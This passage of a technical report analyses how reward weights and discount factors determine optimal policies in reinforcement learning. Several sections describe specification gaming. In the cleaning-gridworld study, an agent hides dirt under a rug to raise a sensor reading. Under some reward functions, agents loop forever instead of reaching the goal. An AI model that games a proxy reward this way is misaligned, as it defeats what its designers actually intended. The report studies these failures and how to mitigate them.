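| Straight to the goal | 0.387 | 0 | 6.51 |
| Looping forever | 0 | 2.12 | 10 |

The totals do not depend on the weights, so a program can compute the totals once and then evaluate any combination of weights with a few multiplications. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses the most detailed version of this idea, in which every state-action pair has its own feature. The totals are then the expected discounted numbers of visits to each pair.

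When transitions are random, the totals solve one linear equation per state, just as returns do. The solution is

μᵢ = (I − γP)⁻¹φᵢ,

where P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix. The entries of the inverse are ratios of polynomials in γ, and the degrees of these polynomials are at most the number of states. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues show that their common denominator is positive for every γ from 0 up to 1, so a policy's value never jumps as γ changes.

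### Policy regions in the weights

In the loop example at γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal is better than looping when

0.387G − 2.12b − 3.49c > 0.

With G = 10 and c = 0, this gives the earlier limit of 1.83 on the bonus.

In a task with many decisions, a policy is optimal if changing its action in any single state would not improve it. This condition gives one linear inequality for each alternative action in each state. A grid with nine squares and four possible moves has 262,144 deterministic policies, but 27 inequalities describe the region where a given policy is optimal.

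Because a policy's value is linear in the weights, a policy that is optimal at two settings of the weights is also optimal at every setting on the straight line between them. If the same policy is optimal with a bonus of 0.5 and with a bonus of 1.5, the designer doesn't need to test a bonus of 1. This doesn't hold for γ. A policy that is optimal at two values of γ may not be optimal between them, as the loop example showed.

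Second, raising a weight can't lower the optimal total of its feature. When only one weight varies, each policy's return plotted against that weight is a straight line whose slope is the policy's total for that feature. The optimal return is the highest of these lines at each weight, which gives a convex curve called the *upper envelope*. The curve's slope increases at every corner, and the corners occur at the switching values.

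A program can trace the envelope without computing every line. It finds the optimal policy at one weight, calculates the weight at which each alternative action would become equally good, moves to the nearest of these weights, switches to the new action and repeats. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does this with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. It varies a trial value for the average reward, in tasks where the designer wants rewards to be high on average and to vary little.

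### The 4×3 grid

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions* shows how much a single weight can matter. Its example is a grid four squares wide and three high, with squares labelled (column, row) from the bottom left and a wall at (2,2). The agent starts at (1,1). Entering (4,3) gives +1, entering (4,2) gives −1, and either ends the episode. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Every other square gives the same step reward r, and there is no discounting.

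The return of any policy that eventually exits is therefore r times the expected number of moves, plus the chance of ending at +1, minus the chance of ending at −1. At (3,2), for example, which is beside the bad exit, moving up towards the good exit has a value of 0.753 + 2.329r, where 2.329 is the expected number of moves. Stepping into the bad exit has a value of −0.818 + 1.376r. The two values are equal at r ≈ −1.65. Below that point, stepping into the bad exit is better because it takes fewer moves on average.

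Tracing every such crossing gives nine switching values and ten policies. At each of the first eight switches, the optimal action changes in only one square.

| Step reward r | Change from the row above | Average moves from the start | Chance of ending at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6497 | (heads for the nearest exit, even −1) | 5.02 | 11% |
| −1.6497 to −1.5643 | (3,2): up, not into −1 | 5.13 | 21% |
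| −1.5643 to −0.7311 | (3,1): up, not right | 5.91 | 81% |
| −0.7311 to −0.4526 | (1,1): up, not right | 6.33 | 96% |
| −0.4526 to −0.0850 | (4,1): left, not into −1 | 6.36 | 97% |
| −0.0850 to −0.0448 | (2,1): left, not right | 6.68 | 99% |
| −0.0448 to −0.0274 | (3,1): left, not up | 6.68 | 99% |
| −0.0274 to −0.0221 | (3,2): left into the wall, not up | 7.68 | 100% |
| −0.0221 to 0 | (4,1): down into the wall, not left | 7.68 | 100% |
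| Above 0 | avoids both exits forever | endless | 0% |

The average number of moves never falls as r rises, as the envelope implies. The chance of success changes much less evenly. At r = −1.5643, changing the action in one square raises it from 21% to 81%, but the two policies have the same return from the start, −8.62, because the gain from the extra successes exactly offsets the penalty for the extra moves.

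Near zero, the agent becomes extremely cautious. At (3,2), it pushes against the wall on its left, because a sideways slip then moves it up or down, never into the bad exit. It may bump into the wall many times before it gets away.

The textbook chapter gives four of these ranges, along with the policy at r = −0.04, and mentions six other optimal policies. It prints −1.6284 and −0.4278 where the exact values are −1.6497 and −0.4526. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, draws the arrows for each published range. For the most negative range, the arrow at (3,2) points towards the good exit, which is correct only down to r = −1.6497. A *Homework Assignment* (2023) from an introductory AI course asks students to find all the thresholds and suggests first proving that a fixed policy's value is linear in r.

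Published solutions of this grid can differ because they assign rewards slightly differently. Hahsler's runnable code in *MDP* omits the step cost from the final move into an exit, which raises the value of the start at r = −0.04 from the textbook's 0.705 to 0.745. All policies that exit gain the same 0.04, so the switches between them do not move. With discounting, the gain would depend on when the agent exits, and the switches could move.

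### Policy regions in the discount factor

Smallwood studied the effect of γ in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (1966), because decision makers often don't know their discount factor precisely. The range of γ splits into finitely many intervals, and he proved that the optimal policies in neighbouring intervals differ in only one state. If a task contains two identical junctions, both actions change at the same γ, and the theorem allows for this by placing a zero-width interval between the two changes. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites a stronger version, in which, on each interval, the whole set of optimal policies stays constant and the optimal value is a smooth function of γ.

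To find a boundary, take two policies that differ in one state. At an indifference point they have the same value v in every state, so

Δq + γΔP·v = 0.

Here Δq is the difference in expected immediate reward between the two actions, and ΔP is the difference in their transition probabilities. Substituting v = (I − γP)⁻¹q and multiplying out the denominator gives a polynomial in γ. Its roots between 0 and 1 are the candidates for the indifference point.

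Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues illustrate this with four states and two actions. Each cell below gives the immediate reward, followed by the probabilities of moving to states 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| State | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8; 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 3; 1/16, 3/8, 3/16, 3/8 |
| 1 | 20; 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | 15; 1/16, 7/16, 1/16, 7/16 |
| 2 | 2; 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4; 1/8, 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 |
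| 3 | 3; 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 40; 1/8, 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 |

At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the optimal policy is [0, 0, 1, 1], listing the actions in order of state. In state 1, changing to action 1 loses 5 at once but makes it more likely that the agent moves to state 1 or state 3, where rewards are high. The indifference equation is

−5 + (7/16)γ(v₁ − v₀ + v₃ − v₂) = 0,

which reduces to 13γ² − 84γ + 20 = 0. Its only root below 1 is γ ≈ 0.248. The next change is in state 0, where the equation becomes 9γ³ − 188γ² − 5536γ + 2560 = 0, with a root at γ ≈ 0.456. The optimal policy is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1] up to 0.248, [0, 1, 1, 1] up to 0.456 and [1, 1, 1, 1] above that.

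The paper instead puts the switches at 0.38 and 0.91. These values don't fit the printed rewards and probabilities, since action 1 is already ahead by about 3.0 in state 1 at γ = 0.38. The paper also gives the middle policy as [0, 1, 0, 1] in the list of intervals but as [0, 1, 1, 1] in the calculation. Only [0, 1, 1, 1] can be right, because [0, 1, 0, 1] differs from each of its neighbours in two states. The switches may come from an earlier version of the example.

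### Finding the roots and following the regions

No general formula gives the roots of polynomials above degree four, and a task with 100 states can produce polynomials of about degree 100. Programs therefore use *root isolation*, which repeatedly halves an interval and counts the roots in each half until every remaining interval is tiny and contains one root. Sturm's theorem gives the exact count from a sequence of remainders, much like those used to find a greatest common divisor. Descartes' rule of signs is faster but gives only an upper limit, based on how often the coefficients change sign.

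Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, follow the optimal policy across the whole range of γ with a single linear programme. They replace γ with the interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ), and let the programme's entries be ratios of polynomials in ρ. The procedure starts at γ = 0 with the action that has the highest immediate reward in each state. For every unused action, the programme contains a polynomial that is positive while that action is worse than the current one. Sturm's theorem locates the first γ at which one of these polynomials reaches zero. The corresponding action then replaces the current one in its state, and the search continues. When γ reaches 1, the procedure has found a Blackwell-optimal policy.

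They apply this to a taxi driver who works in three places and can look for the next fare in two ways. The second way pays less immediately in every place (2.75 against 8 in the first, 15 against 16 in the second, and 4 against 7 in the third), but more often takes the driver to the second place, which is the most profitable. As the discount factor γ rises, the second way becomes optimal in the second place at γ = 0.14, in the third at 0.52 and in the first at 0.79. Above 0.79, the best policy is to choose the lower immediate payment in all three places.

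Smallwood's method needs fewer calculations for each region, but it covers only a range that ends below γ = 1, so it can't identify a Blackwell-optimal policy.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues start from a policy and ask at which discount factors it is optimal. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. List every policy that differs from the given one in a single state. With N states and M actions, there are N(M − 1) of these.
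2. Solve the indifference equation for each and keep the roots at which the given policy is optimal.
3. Sort the roots and test the given policy at the midpoint between each neighbouring pair, and also between the last root and 1.
4. Return every interval whose midpoint passes.

The result can be several separate intervals, as it would be for looping in the loop example. Checking single-state changes is enough because a policy is optimal if no such change improves it. Allamigeon and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that must remain good as γ approaches 1.

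If the program computes each root only to within δ, it can lose up to δ at each end of an interval. This guarantee holds only if the indifference points are more than 2δ apart, so the program may miss a narrower region.

One test of the algorithm was to infer an agent's discount factor from its behaviour. The agent used γ = 0.9 in a series of 20 environments with different rewards and transitions, and the program kept only the values of γ consistent with every observed policy. With 50 states and 7 actions, the range narrowed to between 0.87 and 0.91. With 100 states and 10 actions, both ends of the range rounded to 0.90. These tests assume that the observer knows the rewards exactly and that the agent behaves optimally.

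A policy can also be nearly optimal well outside the region where it is optimal. In the four-state example, the policy [1, 1, 1, 1] is optimal only above 0.456, but solving the equations with the printed data shows that its value is within 10% of the best in every state from about 0.34 upwards. The paper's figure for this boundary is 0.09, which doesn't fit the printed data either. A designer may care more about the near-optimal region, since the loss in value starts from zero at the exact boundary.

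A search for states where the best action depends on γ can skip some states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that, in a deterministic environment where rewards depend only on the state, the best action can depend on γ only if one of the possible next states leads somewhere that another does not. If every choice offers the same options one step later, the choices differ only in the next reward, and γ multiplies that reward equally for every choice.

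### Sweeping over weights and discount factors together

A program can show how the weights and γ interact by solving the task at every point on a grid of their values. The Python code below does this for the loop example using value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that follow.

```python
def solve(gamma, b, c, tol=1e-9):
    # 0 junction, 1-9 route to goal, 10-12 loop, 13 end
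    moves = {0: [(1, c), (10, c)],
             9: [(13, c + 10)], 12: [(0, c + b)]}
    for s in [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11]:
        moves[s] = [(s + 1, c)]
    V = [0.0] * 14
    while True:
        new = V[:]
        for s in moves:
            new[s] = max(r + gamma * V[t] for t, r in moves[s])
        change = max(abs(x - y) for x, y in zip(new, V))
        V = new
        if change < tol * (1 - gamma) / gamma:
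            break
    goal, loop = [r + gamma * V[t] for t, r in moves[0]]
    return goal - loop

for gamma in [0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99]:
    print(gamma, ["goal" if solve(gamma, b, 0) > 0 else "loop"
                  for b in [0.5, 1, 1.5, 2]])
```

The output is a coarse map of the two policy regions:

| γ | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | loop | loop | loop | loop |
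| 0.7 | goal | loop | loop | loop |
| 0.9 | goal | goal | goal | loop |
| 0.95 | goal | goal | loop | loop |
| 0.99 | loop | loop | loop | loop |

The function returns the gap between the two choices, which changes sign at a boundary. To refine a boundary, a program can take two neighbouring points with opposite signs, test the point halfway between them and keep the half where the sign changes. For b = 1, this recovers the two boundaries found by hand.

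At any fixed γ, linear inequalities in the weights define the boundaries between optimal policies. A program can therefore solve for these boundaries exactly and sweep only over γ, which is often better than searching a full grid over both γ and the weights. The γ values should be closer together near 1, because moving from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon tenfold.

Value iteration also takes more computation as γ approaches 1. According to *Making Complex Decisions*, each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. For rewards between −1 and 1, the chapter's formula guarantees an error of at most 0.001 after 94 rounds at γ = 0.9, 1,215 at 0.99 and 14,502 at 0.999. The policy often becomes optimal much sooner. On the 4×3 grid at γ = 0.9, it was optimal after four rounds, when the largest error was still 0.46.

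Policy iteration avoids most of this extra work. It solves the linear equations for the current policy exactly, switches to any better actions it finds, and repeats until it finds none. Solving n equations takes about n³ operations for any γ, although rounding errors get worse near γ = 1. For deterministic tasks such as the loop example, *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) shows that the number of steps a standard linear programming algorithm needs also stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

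### False boundaries

Stopping value iteration too early can put a boundary between optimal policies in the wrong place. In Denis's choice between staying put and walking to a place with higher reward, a program that always stops after 32 iterations would put the switch at γ ≈ 0.95 instead of 0.933, because it leaves out all rewards after the 32nd step.

A fixed stopping threshold causes a similar problem. If a program stops once no value changes by more than 0.001, the remaining error can be as large as 0.001γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.009 at γ = 0.9 but about 1 at γ = 0.999. The code above avoids this by lowering the threshold as γ rises. The threshold reaches zero at γ = 1, so Hahsler's program, which uses the same rule without discounting, runs until rounding leaves the values unchanged. This takes 58 rounds on the 4×3 grid, but the program might never stop in a task where some policy collects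 reward forever.

Ties between actions can also produce policy boundaries that don't exist. When r is above zero on the 4×3 grid, all directions are equally good in most squares, as long as the agent avoids the exits. A program might then report different policies for neighbouring parameter values only because of rounding or the order in which it lists the actions. To avoid this, the program can record the gap between the values of the two best actions. If every state value is accurate to within ε, a gap above 2γ·ε correctly identifies the better action, while a smaller gap leaves the choice undecided.

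Some real boundaries don't affect what the agent does from the start state. On the 4×3 grid, the optimal policy changes at r = −0.0448 and again at −0.0221, but only in squares that the agent can't reach from the start under those policies. Comparing feature totals from the start would show that its behaviour is the same on both sides of each boundary.

### Time limits

If the task has a time limit of T steps, a program can use *backward induction*, which is value iteration started from zero and run for exactly T rounds. The method has no stopping error, but the program must store the best actions from every round.

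Running the code above for exactly 100 rounds, with γ = 1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.1, gives the junction a value of 11.2. This matches the earlier plan of 22 loops followed by a walk to the goal. On the 4×3 grid, *Making Complex Decisions* notes that an agent at (3,1) with three steps remaining must go straight up to have any chance of reaching +1, whereas an agent with 100 steps remaining has time to take the safer route to the left.

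With a time limit, a fixed policy's return is still linear in the weights and is a polynomial in γ. The methods for finding boundaries therefore still apply, but there are many more policies to consider because the action can depend on the time.

Teachers use small grids to teach intuition for these interactions. Swarthmore College's *Lab 5* adapts one such grid, DiscountGrid, from code written at UC Berkeley. The agent can take a nearby exit worth 1 or a distant exit worth 10, and the shorter paths run beside a cliff. Students look for a discount factor, a step reward and a probability of slipping that produce each of five behaviours.

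### Choosing rewards for a target policy

A designer who already knows which policy they want can use the inequalities that define a policy region to find weights that make it optimal. The feature totals are fixed numbers, the weights are the unknowns, and any weights that satisfy the inequalities will work. Setting every weight to zero also satisfies them, because it makes all policies equally good. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* rules this out by requiring a minimum gap between policies that should differ. According to *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ng and Russell used a linear programme of this kind in 2000 to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour.

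Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, add a requirement on the discount factor. They define a reward function's *subjective discount* as the lowest γ̃ for which the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to the task's own γ. Their linear programme keeps each weight between −1 and 1 and maximises the margin δ by which the target action beats every alternative, at both γ and γ̃. A low subjective discount should be useful because engineers often train with a lower γ than the task's own.

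However, the programme checks only the two ends of the range. A policy can be optimal at both γ̃ and γ but not in between, as happens with looping in the loop example. A designer who uses this method should therefore also test some intermediate values.

Sowerby and colleagues sampled about 10 million random reward functions for the 4×3 grid, and only about 5,000 made the target policy optimal. Among these, a low subjective discount was a good though imperfect predictor of fast learning. The random search reduced the subjective discount to about 0.55, and the linear programme reduced it almost to zero. The programme's rewards were −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the bad exit. Over 100,000 steps, the learner's preferred action matched the target policy 88,364 times with these rewards and 83,666 with the original ones. In a separate comparison of rewards designed for different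 values of γ̃, learning was fastest at an intermediate value.

They also compared rewards on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. With +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the best action in the farthest state is ahead by 0.0024. With −1 per step, it is ahead by 0.0485, about 20 times as much. This factor follows from the general rule for constants in the hand calculations, since a step cost of 1 increases the incentive to finish by about 1/(1 − γ), or 20. A goal reward of 20 would create the same gap, but the programme limits rewards to 1. The larger gap is therefore partly due to the scale of the rewards. The step cost also encourages exploration when the learner's estimates start at zero, much as high initial estimates do.

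When Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along the chain and gave each a reward of −0.7 instead of the usual −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. A rough calculation suggests that the agent had little reason to prefer walking to the goal over hovering beside a subgoal. Hovering loses 0.85 per step on average, and walking loses 0.9 per step until the agent arrives, so from the far end of the chain both lose about 17 in total after discounting. When the subgoal rewards were set by the linear programme and rose towards the goal, the subjective discount fell from 0.951 to 0.823 and the agent learned much faster.

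These rewards all stay fixed during training, whereas *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adapts the reward to the learner's current behaviour. In one of its proofs, the designer gives the largest possible penalty to the worst action that the learner still takes in each state, and the largest possible reward to the actions that remain. The learner drops one bad action per round, so it reaches the target policy in no more rounds than there are actions. This learner considers only immediate reward, so the designer has to do all the long-term planning.

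### Rewards that need no map

Sowerby and colleagues' method requires the transition probabilities and the target policy, which designers rarely have. Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, give a rule that needs neither. The designer only sorts the states into obstacles, background and goals, where obstacles and goals end the task, and chooses rewards such that

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

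The middle term is the value of wandering through the background forever. Reaching a goal must be better than this, and hitting an obstacle must be worse.

On the 4×3 grid, where the exits give rewards of +1 and −1, the rule requires the step reward to lie between −(1 − γ) and 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the rule allows any step reward between −0.1 and 0.1. The textbook's step reward of −0.04 satisfies it only if γ is below 0.96. A designer who raises γ to 0.99 without changing the step reward therefore loses the guarantee.

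The guarantee is that the optimal policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on at least one of these counts at some point. This excludes clearly bad policies but doesn't settle trade-offs. If one route is faster and another is safer, either may be Pareto-optimal, and the designer has not said which to prefer. Ranking the rewards in the obvious order (obstacle lowest, then background, then goal) does not guarantee Pareto-optimality. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions with this ranking, and 90.5% led to dominated policies.

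With more than three tiers, all rewards must be zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as the reward of the tier above. One six-tier example in the paper has rewards from 0 at the goal to about −17,000 at the start. At γ = 0.99, if the tier just below the goal has a reward of −0.1, the lowest of six tiers needs a reward below −10 million. A neural network may have trouble learning from rewards that differ so much in size.

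### Where exact methods stop

The computation needed to map optimal policies exactly over γ grows quickly with the size of the problem. For a car-replacement problem with 40 states and 800 state-action pairs, Hordijk and colleagues' method would need a table of 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. They thought a mainframe could probably manage this but recommended methods tailored to the problem. The worst-case complexity of Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues' algorithm includes the term N⁵M, for N states and M actions. With 10 actions, this term is 10¹¹ for 100 states and 10¹⁶ for 1,000 states.

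Solving a task at a single setting takes much less computation, so value iteration and policy iteration can handle far larger tasks. But they need the transition probabilities and a table entry for every state, which rules out backgammon, with its 10²⁰ states, and most robots and video games. For these, researchers have to train an agent at each setting and compare the results. A boundary on the resulting map may mark a change in the optimal policy, or only a point where the learner stops finding it.

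## Controlled experiments with learning agents

In one set of experiments with trained agents, the task was small enough for the agent to replan almost perfectly after each piece of feedback, so the learner's limits hardly mattered.

### Feedback from human trainers

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked people to train a simulated robot with two keys, one for reward (+1) and one for punishment (−1). The robot had to reach a goal 19 moves away on a grid of 30 cells. A program learned to predict the trainer's feedback for each move in each cell, and these predictions became the robot's reward function. Value iteration updated the value of every cell about 40 times per move, so the robot's behaviour stayed close to optimal for the feedback it had received so far.

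Each trainer was randomly given a robot with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Episodes ended at the goal, and training stopped after five successes or 300 moves. Success rates fell as γ rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the goal all five times at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Each group had only 7 to 10 trainers.

Knox and Stone trace this pattern to people's tendency to give more reward than punishment. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including eight whose Tetris programs cleared fewer than ten lines per game. Suppose this tendency raises a trainer's feedback by 0.5 on every move. By the rule for constants from the hand calculations, this ranks policies the same way as a penalty of 0.5γ/(1 − γ) for reaching the goal. The penalty is 1.2 at γ = 0.7, 4.5 at 0.9 and 49.5 at 0.99. At γ = 0 it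 is zero, because the robot compares only the feedback it expects for its next move, and the extra 0.5 raises every option equally.

As in the loop example, a robot with γ = 1 never finishes if it can repeat a loop whose total feedback is positive. Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit* and found at least one in 35 of the 42 learned reward functions. Even among the trainers who gave mostly punishment, half created one.

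Trainers adapted to their robots, too. At γ = 0 they all gave mainly reward, whereas at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave mainly punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group commented that only the punishment key worked. The groups therefore differed in their reward functions as well as in γ.

In a second experiment, Knox and Stone kept the reward functions fixed and varied the discount factor. They used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, and 19 reward functions learned from people who had trained an agent with γ = 0. They trained new agents on each reward function at 15 discount factors. By the end of training, none of the 19 agents with γ = 1 reached the hilltop within the 400-step limit, and only one did at γ = 0.99. Yet for all 19 reward functions, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per episode than the agent with γ = 0. The trainers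 may have tailored their feedback to a short-sighted agent, which would make this comparison unfair to high discount factors. The same pattern appeared in the grid experiment, which doesn't have that weakness.

In their earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied only episodic tasks and suspected that γ = 0 would generally work best. The later paper repeats the grid experiment as a continuing task, in which a robot that reaches the goal returns immediately to the start and keeps collecting reward. With 107 trainers, success rates were similar at every γ below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest share of robots that reached the goal all five times. Because reaching the goal no longer cut off future reward, positive feedback no longer discouraged the robot from reaching it.

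A high γ also helped in the continuing task. Knox and Stone blocked the usual route of the robots that had learned to reach the goal reliably. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A robot with a low γ has learned only which moves the trainer likes, but with a high γ it can also learn that the goal is worth reaching.

This success depended on good planning. In a further experiment at γ = 0.99, some robots planned by searching ahead from their current cell, so nearby cells received most of the updates. They took an average of 272 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for robots that updated every cell equally. This was probably because positive feedback raised the estimated values of visited cells while unvisited cells stayed at zero, so the robots kept returning to familiar places. Making the task continuing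 had removed the penalty for finishing, but a robot that planned less well could still get stuck.

### Hiding dirt from a sensor

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a task with a deliberate loophole. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid has 40 steps to deal with four dirty cells. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or it can hide dirt under a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of clean-looking cells, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is 1 for each unit delivered to the bin.

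During training, the agent received the change in the sensor reading on each step, plus a potential-based shaping term. Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 each time it hid dirt and a penalty of 2 at the end of the episode if it was still carrying any. Both agents used γ = 0.95.

| Policy | Final sensor reading | Units delivered | Times it hid dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy | 23 | 0 | 2 |
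| Trained with penalties | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Hand-written, hides dirt | 24.0 | 0 | – |
| Hand-written, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 | – |

The figures for the hand-written policies, averaged over 20 layouts, show that the sensor can barely distinguish the two ways of cleaning. Vacuuming up dirt raises the reading as much as hiding it does, so without discounting, hiding all four units and delivering all four both earn 4. With discounting, hiding earns more because it requires no trips to the bin.

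Osei proves an accounting identity that holds in every episode:

rise in sensor reading = units delivered + units hidden + units picked up but never delivered.

The penalties apply to the last two terms, so without discounting or shaping, the penalised agent's return is the number of units delivered minus the number hidden or left undelivered. This return rewards the right behaviour.

The numbers in Osei's check of this identity don't quite match the rest of the paper. They imply that the penalised agent picked up one unit and never delivered it, although the paper says its policy doesn't do this. Osei also counts two hidden units for the proxy-trained agent, but a reading of 23 requires three cleared cells.

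The identity is undiscounted, while training used γ = 0.95. What follows from this difference is this report's own inference, which no experiment has tested. Suppose the agent picks up dirt D steps before the end and never delivers it. Valued at the moment of pickup, this earns

1 − 2 × 0.95^D,

which is positive when D is 14 or more. At 30 steps before the end, it is worth +0.57. Without discounting, it would be worth −1. So for most of the episode, the discounted reward ranks picking up dirt and keeping it above leaving it on the floor.

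Delivering the dirt is better still, because it avoids the penalty. The bin is never more than eight moves away on this grid, so an agent with 14 steps left always has time to reach it. Discounting therefore weakens the penalty, but it doesn't make keeping the dirt optimal if we ignore the shaping term. The undelivered unit was probably a failure of learning, and a weak incentive may have contributed. With 30 steps to go, avoiding the penalty is worth only 0.43. The agent also can't observe how many steps remain, so it can't tell when the penalty is close. The penalty for hiding dirt has neither problem, because it arrives on the same step as the hiding. The penalised agent hid nothing.

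It is also unclear whether the shaping term leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The potential is −0.2 times the distance to the agent's next objective. To guarantee an unchanged optimal policy, the potential has to be zero when the episode ends at step 40, and Osei does not say whether the program sets it to zero. If it doesn't, an agent that stops five cells from its objective receives an extra −0.95 on the last step, almost half the penalty for undelivered dirt. This would probably push the agent towards finishing the job, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

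The two agents' training also differed in ways other than the penalties. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each of its training batches. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-trained agent. The penalties alone were apparently not enough for this learner. Both agents trained on a single layout, and their scores come from one final run each. The experiment shows that an agent can discover this loophole by itself, but it can't show how reliably the penalties prevent it.

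### Reward functions written by language models

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied accidental loopholes in reward functions. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write reward functions for small grid tasks, then used those functions to train agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

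One of the generated reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. The rule for constants suggests that circling was close to optimal under this reward. If every step earned the bonus and reaching the goal gave 1, never finishing would be optimal when 0.02γ/(1 − γ) is above 1, or γ is above about 0.98. The true threshold would be somewhat higher because turning earns no bonus. Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.99 throughout, so they did not test whether a lower value would have stopped the circling.

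After a short training run, a program sent the language model its own code, the agent's results and a list of common mistakes, and asked for a revision. In one example, the first draft gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but also 0.01 per step for holding the key. At γ = 0.99, receiving 0.01 per step forever is worth 1, four times the bonus for the door. Agents trained on this draft succeeded 29% of the time. The first revision removed the repeated bonus and rewarded progress across the grid, and success rose to 67%. The final version kept the one-time bonuses and penalised the agent after 60 steps without progress. Agents trained on it succeeded 99% of the time, but they trained for much longer than those using the drafts.

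A one-time bonus can still make a detour worthwhile, as it did in the maze with locked doors. A stagnation penalty works like a step cost that begins late, so it gives a stuck agent a reason to move on. Neither term is potential-based, and Wang and colleagues claim no guarantee for them. They also changed several parts of the reward at each revision, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

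Averaged over ten training runs, the success rates were:

| Task | Goal reward only | First draft | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping at all.

Much of the improvement from revision seems to come from the list of mistakes to avoid, which includes adding per-step bonuses. When the researchers gave the model only the training results for its revision, success was 69% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list, without any diagnosis of the particular reward function, raised these figures to 88% and 71%. In a stricter test, the researchers gave the models equally detailed guidance before the first draft. None of the six differences between first drafts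 and revisions, across three language models and two tasks, was then statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Tuning the reward and the discount factor together

In the studies so far, researchers chose γ and the reward separately. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested whether choosing them separately works in LunarLander, where a simulated probe must land quickly. They paired each of three learning settings, including γ, with each of three reward weights. For every pair, they trained agents ten times at each point on a 100 × 100 grid of values.

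The best weight for approaching the landing pad depended strongly on γ. The best weight for velocity depended less on γ, and the weight for tilting hardly mattered. Some reward weights performed poorly at every value of the learning setting.

The theorem on mismatched discounting may explain the first result. If the approach term is the plain change in distance, a discounting agent behaves as if it received a penalty on every step equal to the weight times (1 − γ) times its distance from the pad. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would then shrink this penalty tenfold unless the designer also raised the weight tenfold. Dierkes and colleagues do not test this explanation.

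They then used a search program to tune only the reward weights, only the learning settings, or both. The scores below are the median distance walked for the simulated robots Humanoid and Ant, and the median dirt removed for Wipe, a task in which a robot arm cleans a table. SAC is another common learning algorithm.

| Task | Defaults | Weights only | Learning settings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
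| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |

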